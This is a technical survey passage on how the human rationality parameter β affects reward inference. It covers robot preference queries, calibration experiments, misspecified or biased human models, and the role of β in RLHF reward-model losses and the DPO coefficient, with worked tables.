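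With the request to focus, a pair of paths that match on the named features has an information gain of zero. Without the request, the score still favors pairs that differ on the poorly taught features, because most of the remaining uncertainty is about those features' weights.

Merker and colleagues tested this on two simulated tasks, carrying a utensil past a stove and carrying coffee past a laptop. Each task had four relevant features and four distractors, and the simulated teacher neglected one or two of the relevant features. The researchers measured the true reward of the 20 paths the robot rated highest. Across 20 combinations of tasks and neglected features, the informed prior beat the usual belief from demonstrations by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest advantage was 30.8%, after four questions.

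The robot had not asked anyone to focus, so it used the same β for every feature, and these gains did not come from feature-level β values. Asking simulated people to focus on one feature helped at first if the teacher had neglected a feature, but performance later declined. Merker and colleagues explain that such answers give no information about how to balance the named feature against the others. As the estimated weight on that feature grows, the other weights must shrink, because the model limits the length of the weight vector to 1.

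Real people benefited more from the request. Twelve participants taught the coffee task with and without the informed prior, and with and without the request to focus, answering 20 questions in each of the four conditions. Both changes significantly improved what the robot learned, and each made the other more effective. The request also made questions easier to answer and reduced the average workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale.

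The difference may arise because simulated people already weigh every feature correctly, so asking them to ignore some only removes information. Real people can't attend to everything and may answer more accurately when they have less to compare. The study's setup also favored the method, because the researchers told the robot which feature was poorly taught and told participants what the robot's goals should be.

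The study also did not measure whether people ignored the other features. One participant was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature, and another preferred to balance them all. In the coffee example, someone who kept thinking about the laptop would pick path B 73% of the time. A robot that had set the laptop's β to zero would wrongly conclude that this person didn't mind it coming close. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the request as the robot learns, but have not tested this.

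### Choosing questions with the wrong β

Even a single β can lead a robot to ask the wrong questions. The table uses the household robot example again, with a person whose true β is 1. The last two rows describe a later stage, when the robot has narrowed the person's favorite speed to between 6 and 8 meters per second.

| Speeds still possible (m/s) | Question (m/s) | Actual information (bits) | Score if the robot assumes β = 100 | Score if the robot assumes β = 0.01 |
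|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 4.9 or 5.1? | 0.007 | 0.998 | 0.0000007 |
| 0 to 10 | 2 or 8? | 0.756 | 0.998 | 0.0004 |
| 6 to 8 | 6 or 8? | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.00002 |
| 6 to 8 | 0 or 8? | 0.003 | 0 | 0.00002 |

If the assumed β is too high, the robot expects a reliable answer even when the options are nearly identical. It then has no reason to prefer the easy question, and information gain is no better than volume removal. The robot also gives the answer too much weight. If it asks about 4.9 and 5.1 meters per second, the person answers wrong 45% of the time, and when they do, the robot nearly rules out the half of the range that contains their favorite speed.

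If the assumed β is too low, the robot prefers large contrasts, which are easy to judge. But it can no longer recognize questions whose answers it should be able to predict. For very small β, information gain is approximately

β² × (variance of the gap) / (8 ln 2)

where the variance is over the robot's belief. The average gap drops out, so it makes no difference to the score whether one option is almost certainly better. In the last two rows, the gap has the same variance for both questions, so the robot rates them equally, although one gives about 60 times as much information as the other.

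Setting β too low therefore wastes questions, while setting it too high can also lead the robot to false conclusions. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues likewise recommend erring toward a low β (*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, 2022).

The driving model has some protection against assuming too high a β. Bıyık and Sadigh allow the weight vector any length up to 1. Only the product of β and the reward scale affects the answers, so this length acts as a β between 0 and 1. The robot can learn that a person is noisier than it first assumed, but not that they are more reliable than the limit allows.

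Bıyık and colleagues suggest learning β together with the weights. The robot could average each question's score over the possible values of β, which takes much more computation, or treat β as one more unknown. The second method is faster to compute, but the robot may then use questions to find out how reliable the person is instead of what they want. The researchers tried it only for the "about equal" threshold δ. Learning was slower than when the robot was given δ, but still faster than when people had to choose one of the two options.

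## Assuming the wrong rationality: experiments with simulated and real people

A robot can also measure β before it asks about the weights, using questions whose correct answers it already knows. In this step, which Ghosal and colleagues call calibration, they give a person a made-up reward, such as 2 points for each step on a red tile and −1 for each step on a blue one, and ask the person to answer as if they wanted those points. The robot then knows the reward gap in every question, so it can pick the β that makes the person's answers most probable.

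Ghosal and colleagues fit β to 20 pieces of feedback, five for each of four made-up rewards. By the Fisher information formula, 20 comparisons give a standard error of at least a third of β, and the fitted β would be infinite for someone who made no mistakes in 20 answers. The researchers wanted to know whether even such a rough estimate beats the usual default of β = 1, which many earlier papers adopted by leaving β out of the formula.

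### Three kinds of feedback on a grid

Their simulated people gave feedback about an agent crossing a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colors. The hidden reward assigns points to each color, and the learner considers 1,000 candidate rewards, scaled so that the squares of the four numbers add up to 1. The people gave three kinds of feedback:

- In a demonstration, the person steers the agent and chooses every move.
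- In a comparison, the person picks the better of two paths.
- In an emergency stop, the person sees a planned path and chooses where the agent should halt.

All three are Boltzmann choices, but from different sets of options. After five pieces of feedback, the researchers had the agent act on the learner's average estimate of the reward and measured the agent's regret. A regret of 0 means the agent did as well as possible, and 1 means it did no better than an agent moving at random.

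When people were much noisier than β = 1, the fitted β led to far lower regret than the default and about the same regret as the true β. When people were more reliable than β = 1, the default did about as well as the fitted value.

Calibration also helped with some systematic errors. Ghosal and colleagues simulated myopic people, who give too little weight to later rewards, and people with an "extremal" bias, who care more about the best moment on a path than about the total. For people with both biases, average regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 when the learner knew the exact biases. A biased person's choices match the displayed reward less often, so the fitted β is lower and the learner gives those choices less weight.

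This didn't work for optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. The β that best described an optimist varied from one reward to another, so a value fitted to the made-up rewards was a poor match for the real one. With some strong biases, all the candidate rewards fit about equally well, so no choice of β could identify the right one.

### Why too high is worse than too low

The asymmetry appears even in the earlier problem, where two options are 1 point apart and the learner has to find out which is better. The table gives the learner's expected log loss in bits after one answer. A learner that ignored the answer would have a loss of 1 bit.

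| True β | Assumes 0.5 | Assumes 1 | Assumes 2 | Assumes 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 2.73 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

A learner that assumes a β of 0.5 when the true value is 5 wastes most of the information in the answer but still does better than if it hadn't asked, while one that assumes 5 when the true value is 0.5 does much worse than if it had ignored the answer. In each row, the loss starts at 1 bit for an assumed β of zero, falls until the assumed value reaches the true one, and then rises without limit. The same is true for any number of answers to this question, so underestimating β is never worse than ignoring the person, but overestimating it can be arbitrarily bad.

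Ghosal and colleagues give a similar explanation. The probability of a person's mistake under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. If the learner assumes β = 4 for a teacher whose β is 0.5, it expects the teacher to pick the banana over the apple once in 26 billion queries instead of once in 21. A single mistake can therefore make the learner almost rule out the true reward.

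They also argue that assuming a low β does no harm when the person never errs. According to their Proposition 1, the true reward is then among the best-fitting rewards, whatever β the learner assumes. But the proof leaves out the denominator of the choice rule, and the claim is false without limits on the candidate rewards. With an assumed β of 0.5, the answer "apple" has a probability of 95.3% if the reward gap is 6 points and 99.8% if it is 12. Widening the gap always raises the probability further, so no reward fits errorless answers best.

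Fixing the length of the weight vector, as the grid experiments do, prevents this, but the wrong weights may still fit a single answer better than the true ones. Suppose a diner cares only about cleanliness, with a weight of 1, and chooses a restaurant that is 3 points cleaner and 4 points milder than another. Weights of 0.6 on cleanliness and 0.8 on mildness have the same length but give a gap of 5 points instead of the true 3, so they fit the answer better. The true weights fit best only after many answers about pairs whose differences are spread evenly over all directions.

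Proposition 2, that a higher assumed β always makes the learner more confident, also needs a qualification. The proof compares only β = 0 and β = ∞. If the learner is deciding whether the gap is +2 or +6, the answer "apple" tells it nothing at either of those values and shifts its belief only at values between them.

The advice to err on the low side still holds after these corrections, but it depends on what the learner needs. Ghosal and colleagues found that underestimating β left regret almost unchanged but increased the squared error of the estimated rewards. They suggest this is because two rewards can differ by a constant and still lead to the same behavior. Averaging probably contributes too. A learner that underestimates β still treats many candidate rewards as plausible, and their average is shorter than any one of them. Shrinking all four numbers equally doesn't change which path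 is best.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found the same asymmetry with a different learning method. They trained it on 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations in gridworlds, with every combination of four true and four assumed values of β. With few demonstrations, it did best when the assumed β was lower than the true one. With more, matching the true β mattered more, though a slight underestimate still seemed safer than an overestimate. In the table above, by contrast, the true β always gives the lowest loss. Bajgar and colleagues used an approximate belief and scored the probability that the learner gave to the best action. Either could explain why a value below the truth did better.

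### When a comparison reveals more than a demonstration

Ghosal and colleagues found that when people were equally rational in all kinds of feedback, demonstrations gave the most information at high β. At low β, comparisons gave more than demonstrations, even though a person giving a demonstration chooses from every possible path.

They explain this with a small artificial problem. In a version with simple numbers, a robot thinks a person is equally likely to want it to go north, south, east or west. The person demonstrates by picking one of 20 moves: one full step and four slightly different half steps in each direction. A full step earns 2 points in the direction the person wants, −2 in the opposite direction and 0 sideways. A half step earns half as much. The robot could instead ask the person to choose between a full step north and a full step south.

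| β | Information from a demonstration (bits) | Information from the comparison (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 1.86 | 0.50 |

A very noisy person picks a half step about 80% of the time, and a half step is weaker evidence than a full step. The comparison excludes half steps, but it can give at most half a bit, because half the time the person wants to go east or west and has no reason to prefer either option. A reliable person's demonstration identifies one of four directions, which is worth 2 bits.

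Several robotics projects begin with demonstrations and then refine the result with comparisons. Ghosal and colleagues argue that this is the wrong order for some people. A robot that chooses which kind of feedback to request uses β both to make that choice and to interpret the response. In one simulation, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for emergency stops and 10 for comparisons. A robot that assumed 1 for all three underestimated the quality of the comparisons, and most of the harm came from asking for the wrong feedback. In another simulation, the robot assumed 10 when the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for emergency stops. It still correctly asked mostly for demonstrations, but trusted them too much.

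### Seven people with arrow keys

Ghosal and colleagues then tested calibration on seven people, aged 21 to 58. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The researchers deliberately made demonstrations hard by having the agent move six times a second and keep sliding in the same direction if the person didn't press a key in time. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how many steps each path spent on each color.

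The researchers set aside one of the five rewards at a time, fitted β to the person's feedback on the other four, and used that β to try to infer the reward they had set aside. They compared the result with what they got by assuming β = 1.

| Feedback | Did fitting β help? | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Yes | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | No significant difference | 0.34 |
| Robot chooses between the two | Yes, by the most | 0.0001 |

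People answered the comparisons almost perfectly, so the exact β made little difference. Fitting β helped most when the robot could choose the kind of feedback, because the fitted β also led it to choose the easier kind.

The study has only 35 trials, five from each person, so the trials are not independent. It also measured how well people pursue a reward shown on the screen. Someone who can add up colored tiles accurately may still be inconsistent about what they want for dinner. Calibration would then overestimate β, which is more harmful than underestimating it. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that giving people a reward to pursue may be difficult in other settings, and suggest that a learner could fit β while averaging over the possible rewards.

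### Biases that reveal more than rational behavior

A learner that knows exactly how a person is biased can do more than give their choices less weight. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared what a learner could infer from rational people with what it could infer from people with one of eight kinds of irrationality, when it knew the kind and degree.

The experiment used 20 random decision problems, each with ten states and two actions per state. Three states gave rewards, and the learner had to infer which of 64 reward combinations was correct from 3, 15 or 30 observed actions. The simulated irrational people included Boltzmann choosers, optimists, several kinds of myopic planner and people who misjudged how predictable the world is. Some cared only about peak rewards, and others felt losses and gains on a distorted scale (prospect bias).

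After 30 actions, each kind of irrationality except prospect bias, at its most informative setting, gave a lower log loss than rational behavior. Strong optimism did best. "Illusion of control" was second, at a setting that describes the opposite bias, in which people think all possible outcomes of an action are nearly equally likely. Boltzmann choice with β = 10 was third. Chan and colleagues chose each setting after seeing the results, and at many other settings the irrational people were less informative than rational ones.

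The reason is that a rational person often does the same thing under many different rewards. In a second experiment, on a small grid, a rational person always took a detour around a hole to reach a large reward, no matter what a smaller, nearer reward was worth. A myopic person who planned five steps ahead went for the smaller reward whenever it was worth anything, so their choice revealed whether it had any value.

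Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulator. A driver wants to merge into the right lane while keeping up speed, and the learner must infer which of four weights the driver puts on speed. The planning horizon is the number of steps the driver looks ahead.

| Planning horizon | Log loss | Information gain | Information gain in bits | Similarity to true weights | Normalized return |
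|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 | 0.81 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The log loss and the information gain add up to 1.386, the natural logarithm of 4, so Chan and colleagues measured both in nats. The fourth column shows the gain converted to bits, out of a possible 2. The most farsighted driver merges between two other cars under all four weights and so reveals almost nothing. The shortsighted drivers also merge if they care little about speed, but swerve off the road to overtake if they care a lot. The learner would gain 1.00 bits if the driver swerved under two of the four weights, and 0.81 bits if the driver swerved under only one.

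The last two columns come from a second method, which estimates a single set of weights. A similarity of 1 means their relative sizes are exactly right, and a return of 1 means a car using them drives as well as possible. The shortest horizon gave the most accurate weights, but the middle one gave the best driving. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers started its search at the true weights. Even so, with a horizon of 7 the search ended far from them.

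### What the choice probabilities reveal and what one answer reveals

Chan and colleagues also prove that Boltzmann choosers can be arbitrarily more informative than rational ones. In their Proposition 2, a person repeatedly chooses between an option worth nothing and an option worth a whole number of points, from 1 up to any chosen maximum. A rational person always takes the second option, so the learner never finds out what it is worth. A Boltzmann-rational person takes it with a different probability for each value, so a learner that knew the probability exactly would know the value. The learner would gain 2 bits of information if there were four possible values, and about 20 bits if there were a million.

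But the learner sees only choices, not probabilities. With four equally likely values and β = 1, one choice gives 0.067 bits of information, far below the maximum of 1 bit. Telling a value of 3 from a value of 4 means distinguishing an error rate of 4.7% from one of 1.8%, which takes several hundred answers. The proposition also holds at β = 100, even though the person would probably never make a mistake in a lifetime of answers.

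The random decision problems don't have this limitation, because there Chan and colleagues measured what the learner inferred from at most 30 actions.

### When a wrong model is worse than none

The benefits of bias disappear if the learner assumes the wrong bias. Chan and colleagues repeated the inference with a learner that treated everyone as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. In the random problems, the loss from using the wrong model was much larger than any difference between biases. In some cases, the learner would have done better to ignore the person and keep its initial belief.

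In their grid, a myopic person walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. A learner that assumes the person is farsighted concludes that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one, or more. Observing the same behavior again makes the learner more certain of this conclusion.

However, an imperfect model of the person's bias can still help. A learner given the type of bias but not its degree usually did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. A learner that correctly modeled the person as myopic also did better, even when it assumed the wrong kind of myopia, such as a fixed horizon instead of steep discounting.

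Chan and colleagues suggest another possibility, training people to act myopically when they teach robots. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests a related idea, getting people to answer in line with the learner's model. One method showed people the hidden reward, which developers could not do in practice because they are trying to learn that reward. Another trained people to follow a particular model, and a third reworded the question. Rewording had significant effects only for some models in some settings.

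Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, keep people's answers unchanged but give each answer its own β. They ask a language model how likely it is that a cognitive bias, such as anchoring on a first impression, explains the answer. The more likely this is, the closer they set β to zero. They tested the method on questions designed to trigger such biases, with simulated annotators who gave the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. A chatbot trained with the adjusted β values answered 67.6% of new questions correctly, compared with about 1.7% for chatbots trained with any fixed β. The model scored 42.4% before this training.

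No fixed β could have worked, because with three biased labels for every correct one, the biased response gets the higher score at any β. The correct response scores higher only if the β on correct labels is more than three times the β on biased ones. The method therefore depends on how well the judge recognizes bias. Accuracy improved by at most 1 percentage point on the kinds of bias that the judge recognized less than 55% of the time.

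### How wrong can a model be?

Every model of people is at least slightly wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that small errors in the model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but their proof relies on a very unusual hypothetical person.

In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a hidden parameter θ determines whether high or low numbers are better. The learner's model of the person is correct except that, when θ is close to 0, the person is vastly more likely than the model predicts to pick a number from one tiny interval near 1. The interval can be so narrow that the person and the model almost never differ. But if the one choice the learner observes falls in that interval, the learner concludes that θ is close to 1. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice,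 because the person's quirk has to match the data exactly. The theorem also requires a continuous range of actions, so it doesn't apply to questions with two answers.

Their second theorem is more encouraging. It applies if the log probability of each action, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downward everywhere by at least some amount c. Then

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence

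where the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's true choice probabilities and the model's, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The error here is the difference between what the wrong model and the correct model would infer from the same data, so it excludes errors from having too little data.

The published proof drops a term that can be positive, but with unlimited data a shorter argument gives the same bound. No model can fit the choices better than the process that produced them, so moving from the true reward to the best-fitting one improves the wrong model's average log probability by at most the divergence. If that move has length d, the curvature means the improvement is also at least cd²/2, and combining these two limits gives the bound.

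For pairwise answers, c is the lowest Fisher information per answer over the candidate gaps, calculated with the assumed β. In the fruit example, assuming β = 1 instead of 0.5 halved the inferred gap from 6 points to 3, a squared error of 9. If the candidate gaps go up to 6, the theorem guarantees only that the squared error is below 78. The bound is this loose because, under the assumed model, the teacher almost never errs at a gap of 6, so the Fisher information there is only 0.0025. Assuming a high β therefore makes the theorem's guarantee weaker.

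The curvature condition can also fail for ordinary behavior. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid on which going up is the best move only if a reward is worth less than 4 points or more than 6, so seeing someone go up is evidence for two separate ranges of values. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats the problem more generally and looks for necessary and sufficient conditions for inference to tolerate a given error in the model.

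Hong and colleagues tested more natural errors by simulating people who were myopic or underestimated the chance of slipping off course. They also used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad, and the learner had to infer where the pad was. Some simulated players misjudged their engines, and others had not finished learning to play. In all these cases, small differences between the learner's model and the simulated person led to small errors in the inferred reward.

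The researchers then recorded ten people playing the game and trained a program to imitate them. The people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers started with a model of a near-optimal player. As they blended in more of the imitation, the inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate, and there was no sign that a small modeling error caused a large mistake. However, the "true" player in this test was the imitation program itself, so the blend could reach an exactly correct model. Developers usually have a harder time improving their models.

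These results are compatible with those of Chan and colleagues, whose learner was often wrong about the kind of bias as well as its strength. The theorem's upper bound on the damage is proportional to the error in the model, so it can be too high to be useful when that error is large.

### Teachers who are still learning

Hong and colleagues' unfinished players raise a further problem, because a real beginner improves while the learner watches. Someone who has just subscribed to a film service may try several genres before settling on thrillers, so their early choices are weak evidence of what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what a learner can infer from such a teacher's choices without asking questions. They prove theorems and report no experiments.

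The first assumption is only that the teacher's average shortfall, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks toward zero. The learner can then find the best option by assuming it is the teacher's latest choice. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the learner's total shortfall exceeds the teacher's by at most 1 point. But the learner can't find out anything else with certainty. If thrillers are the best genre, a teacher who always chooses them satisfies the assumption whether the other genres are nearly as good or worthless.

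The second kind of teacher chooses by the Boltzmann rule, using estimates of the rewards that gradually become accurate. This teacher keeps choosing inferior options now and then, so the learner can recover the whole reward from how often each option comes up:

R(a) = (1/β) × [ln(share of a) − average of ln(share) over all options] + a constant

With two options, this formula inverts the choice rule from the first section. It works because early mistakes make up a shrinking share of the record. Suppose a teacher with β = 0.5 first thinks that apples and bananas are equally good, then learns after 100 choices that the true gap is 6 points. The formula gives a gap of about 4.6 points after 1,000 choices and 5.8 after 10,000.

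The guarantee covers only the period after the teacher has tried every option at least once. The bound on the error also grows as the rarest choice becomes rarer, so a teacher with a high β again takes much longer to reveal how bad the bad options are. The learner must also know β, and β must stay fixed while the teacher's estimates improve. A beginner whose choices also become more consistent with practice would violate that assumption, and a β measured late would be too high for the early choices.

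## Language-model reward models: where the rationality parameter went

Chatbot developers don't know their annotators' β either, and few try to estimate it. The usual formula for training a reward model doesn't include β, but β still affects the result because it scales the scores the model learns.

### From the choice rule to the training loss

A reward model for chatbots is a neural network. For each comparison, let g be its score for the response the annotator chose minus its score for the one they rejected. If the scores were the hidden rewards, the choice rule would give the annotator's answer a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−βg)). To make the recorded answers as probable as possible, developers would have to multiply thousands of probabilities, which gives a number too small to compute with. They average the logarithms instead, and reverse the sign so that lower is better:

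Loss = average of ln[1 + exp(−βg)]

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the version in general use, which is

Loss = average of ln[1 + exp(−g)]

This is the same formula with β set to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as logistic regression on score differences.

Setting β to 1 doesn't commit developers to any view of their annotators, because the network can stretch or shrink its scores to fit. As in the fruit example, if the true β is 0.5, two responses that are 6 points apart get scores that differ by 3. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network,

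score = β × hidden reward + a constant for each prompt

The constant can differ from prompt to prompt because annotators normally compare two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels out.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) adapts the earlier derivation from random noise to reach the same loss. In this version, each annotator answers consistently but adds a personal bias to every response's value, and the randomness comes from which annotator answers. The spread of the biases takes the place of 1/β, so a low β may reflect disagreement among annotators as well as carelessness.

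### When the missing unit matters

The reward's unit often makes no difference. For example, a developer who generates 500 responses and keeps the one with the highest score needs only the ranking. Sun and colleagues argue that any increasing function of the hidden reward is enough for this. As a simpler alternative to the usual loss, they propose an ordinary classifier that takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison.

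Changing only the scale of the scores also doesn't change how they rank gambles, as with the levers in the first section. The scale becomes a problem when developers combine the scores with something else.

The scale of the scores matters, for example, when averaging several reward models. Suppose one model learned from annotators with β = 2 and estimates that response A is 1 point better than response B. Another learned from annotators with β = 0.5 and estimates that B is 3 points better. Each score difference is β times the difference in points, so the first model puts A ahead by 2 and the second puts B ahead by 1.5. The average score favors A, even though the average in points favors B. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's choices between short video clips. They fitted several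 networks and put each one's output on a common scale before averaging.

Adding a bonus raises the same problem. Horter and colleagues reward their chatbot with the reward model's score, plus 2 if the answer is in a readable format or minus 2 if it isn't. The format matters far more than the content if the scores of good and bad answers differ by 0.5, but hardly matters if they differ by 20.

The most common case is a penalty. RLHF usually maximizes the average score minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the chatbot and its starting version, which keeps the chatbot from drifting too far. Rafailov and colleagues give the solution:

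new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(score / λ)

The table applies this to two responses that are 6 points apart and that the starting version produces equally often.

| Annotators' β | Score gap | Odds of the better response, λ = 1 | Odds of the better response, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 4.5 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 20 to 1 | 403 to 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 403 to 1 | about 163,000 to 1 |

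Doubling the annotators' β has the same effect as halving the penalty weight λ, so a developer who tunes λ by trial and error compensates for β without knowing it. If the developer later hires more consistent annotators and keeps the same λ, the chatbot will move further from its starting version, even though the responses are worth the same as before.

### The β in direct preference optimization

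Rafailov and colleagues use the solution above to train a chatbot without a separate reward model, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

score = λ × ln(new probability / old probability) + a constant for each prompt

The constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Writing A for the log ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, the score gap g becomes λA, so the loss is

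Loss = average of ln[1 + exp(−λA)]

The paper calls this coefficient β instead of λ, and most later work does the same. It takes the rationality parameter's place in the choice rule, but it comes from the penalty. *SP^2DPO* (2026), a variant that works pair by pair, also traces it to the penalty. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes it as a conversion from log ratios to reward units.

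A DPO setting of 0.1 therefore doesn't mean that the annotators answered almost at random. If they chose the better response 95.3% of the time, λA is 3, and the log ratios differ by 30 at a setting of 0.1 and by 6 at 0.5. The lower setting lets the chatbot change more in response to the same answers.

If we put the annotators' own β back into the formula, the coefficient becomes λβ. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) expresses this coefficient as the penalty weight divided by the scale of the annotators' noise, and points out that the data can't separate the two.

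Both meanings appear in the training settings that Horter and colleagues list. One β, between 0 and 1, describes how much to trust a comparison. Another "beta", fixed at 0.04, is the weight on the penalty.

### Errors that ignore the size of the gap

Christiano and colleagues also left β out of their formula, but they added another allowance for mistakes. They assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, so the probability of an answer became

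P = 0.05 + 0.9 / (1 + exp(−g))

Their reason was that people have a constant chance of making a mistake, however large the gap in reward. The contractors in the study took three to five seconds per comparison, so some mistakes seem likely.

The allowance changes how strongly a mistake affects training. When an annotator chooses the option the model scores lower, the "pull" in the table is the rate at which the loss would fall as the gap between the two scores narrowed.

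| Score gap | Loss, Boltzmann errors only | Loss, with 10% random answers | Pull, Boltzmann errors only | Pull, with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 2.13 | 1.85 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 4.02 | 2.72 | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 6.00 | 2.95 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 2.99 | 1.00 | 0.001 |

With Boltzmann errors alone, the loss from a mistaken answer grows roughly linearly with the gap in scores, so one misplaced click on an obvious pair can outweigh hundreds of correct answers. With the allowance for slips, the loss never exceeds 3, and answers that contradict a large gap have almost no effect on training. This protects the model from slips, but it also means that a correct answer has almost no effect when the model's scores are badly wrong.

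Another drawback of the allowance for random answers is that the formula limits an annotator's accuracy to 95%. If an annotator chooses the better response 95.3% of the time, like the teacher in the fruit example, the best-fitting gap is infinite. The standard loss for language models doesn't include this allowance.

Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, tested what happens when slips are common and the model doesn't allow for them. They work on educational assessment, where teachers rank essays by comparing them in pairs. They simulated 100 comparisons among ten pieces of work and replaced some of the answers with coin tosses. At a moderate level of noise, the ranking typically had 2 of the 45 pairs in the wrong order, whether 30% of the answers were coin tosses or none were. When every answer was a coin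 toss, about half the pairs were wrong.

Coin-toss answers don't change the ranking, because a coin toss favors neither side, but they shrink large score gaps proportionally more than small ones. If 30% of answers are coin tosses, a Boltzmann model fitted to a large number of answers turns score gaps of 1 and 6 into gaps of about 0.7 and 1.7. The larger gap is then about 2.6 times the smaller one instead of 6 times.

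Jayasinghe and colleagues suggest that schools could save money by replacing some teachers' judgments with random outcomes. A school would do better to leave those comparisons out, because random outcomes carry no information about the essays.

### When the answers never conflict

The best-fitting gap between two responses is infinite if annotators always choose the same one. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) cites a condition from 1957 for when finite estimates exist. In any division of the items into two groups, each group must have at least one win against the other.

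The usual remedy is regularization, which adds a term to the loss to discourage extreme scores. A ridge penalty, for example, adds a multiple of the squared scores. The paper develops another approach, which adds imaginary comparisons to the data. The table shows the score gap each remedy produces when one response has won every comparison. The ridge penalty in the table is half the squared gap, added to the total loss, and the imaginary data are one win for each response.

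| Wins in a row | Gap with the ridge penalty | Gap with imaginary comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 5.2 | 6.9 |

The same record of answers gives different reward gaps depending on the remedy, and none of them measures how much better the preferred response is. Stopping training early has the same problem, because the gap depends on when training stops. Under simple gradient descent on a single gap, each tenfold increase in training steps adds about 2.3 to it.

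This problem is common in language-model data. Sun and colleagues note that each response typically appears in only one comparison, so the preferred response has won every comparison it was in. The reward gaps stay finite only because the network applies the same weights to many similar responses, and annotators don't always favor the same kind. If the network is flexible enough to memorize each preference answer, nothing keeps the gaps finite.

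Sun and colleagues prove that the estimated reward gaps converge to the true gaps, in units where β is 1, if the hidden reward is a smooth enough function of the features and the network fits the data closely. Their error bound contains the factor 1/[p(1 − p)], where p is close to the probability of the expected answer. The bound is therefore weakest for pairs in which one response is much better than the other, so they recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in value.

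Several research groups have tried to restrain the scores directly:

- Christiano and colleagues penalized large network weights. They adjusted the penalty to keep the loss on held-out answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training answers.
- *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) studies annotators who give graded answers instead of simply picking a side. Without regularization, the scores of both chosen and rejected responses ran off to extreme values. With it, they remained stable, and a stronger penalty gave slightly smaller scores.
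- *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a penalty that grows as the predicted probability of an answer nears 1.

In DPO, the same problem disables the penalty that should keep the chatbot near its starting version. If the answers never conflict, λA grows without limit whatever λ is, so the chatbot learns never to produce the rejected response. Sun and colleagues credit Azar and colleagues (2023) with pointing out that consistent answers can make DPO overfit.

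### Choosing which responses to compare

The scale of the scores also matters when a learner uses them to decide what to ask next. The method that Shen and colleagues developed scores a whole batch of comparisons at once. For each pair, let d be the list of differences between the two responses in the features that feed the network's final layer, and p the model's probability that the first response wins. The Fisher information for the final layer's weights is the matrix

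Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ

and the learner chooses the batch with the largest determinant, a rule known as D-optimality. A large determinant means that the answers should pin down all the weights together.

This example uses two features. The batch already contains one pair with p = 0.5, whose members differ by 1 on the first feature. The table compares three candidates for the second pair.

| Second pair | p | Determinant |
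|---|---|---|
| Differs by 1 on the first feature | 0.5 | 0 |
| Differs by 1 on the second feature | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| Differs by 1 on the second feature | 0.95 | 0.0119 |

The first candidate gives no information about the second feature. The last gives little because its answer is nearly certain. Simpler rules each fail to account for one of these problems. Entropy sampling, which picks the pairs closest to 50–50, scores the first two candidates equally, and a rule that uses only the spread of features scores the last two equally.

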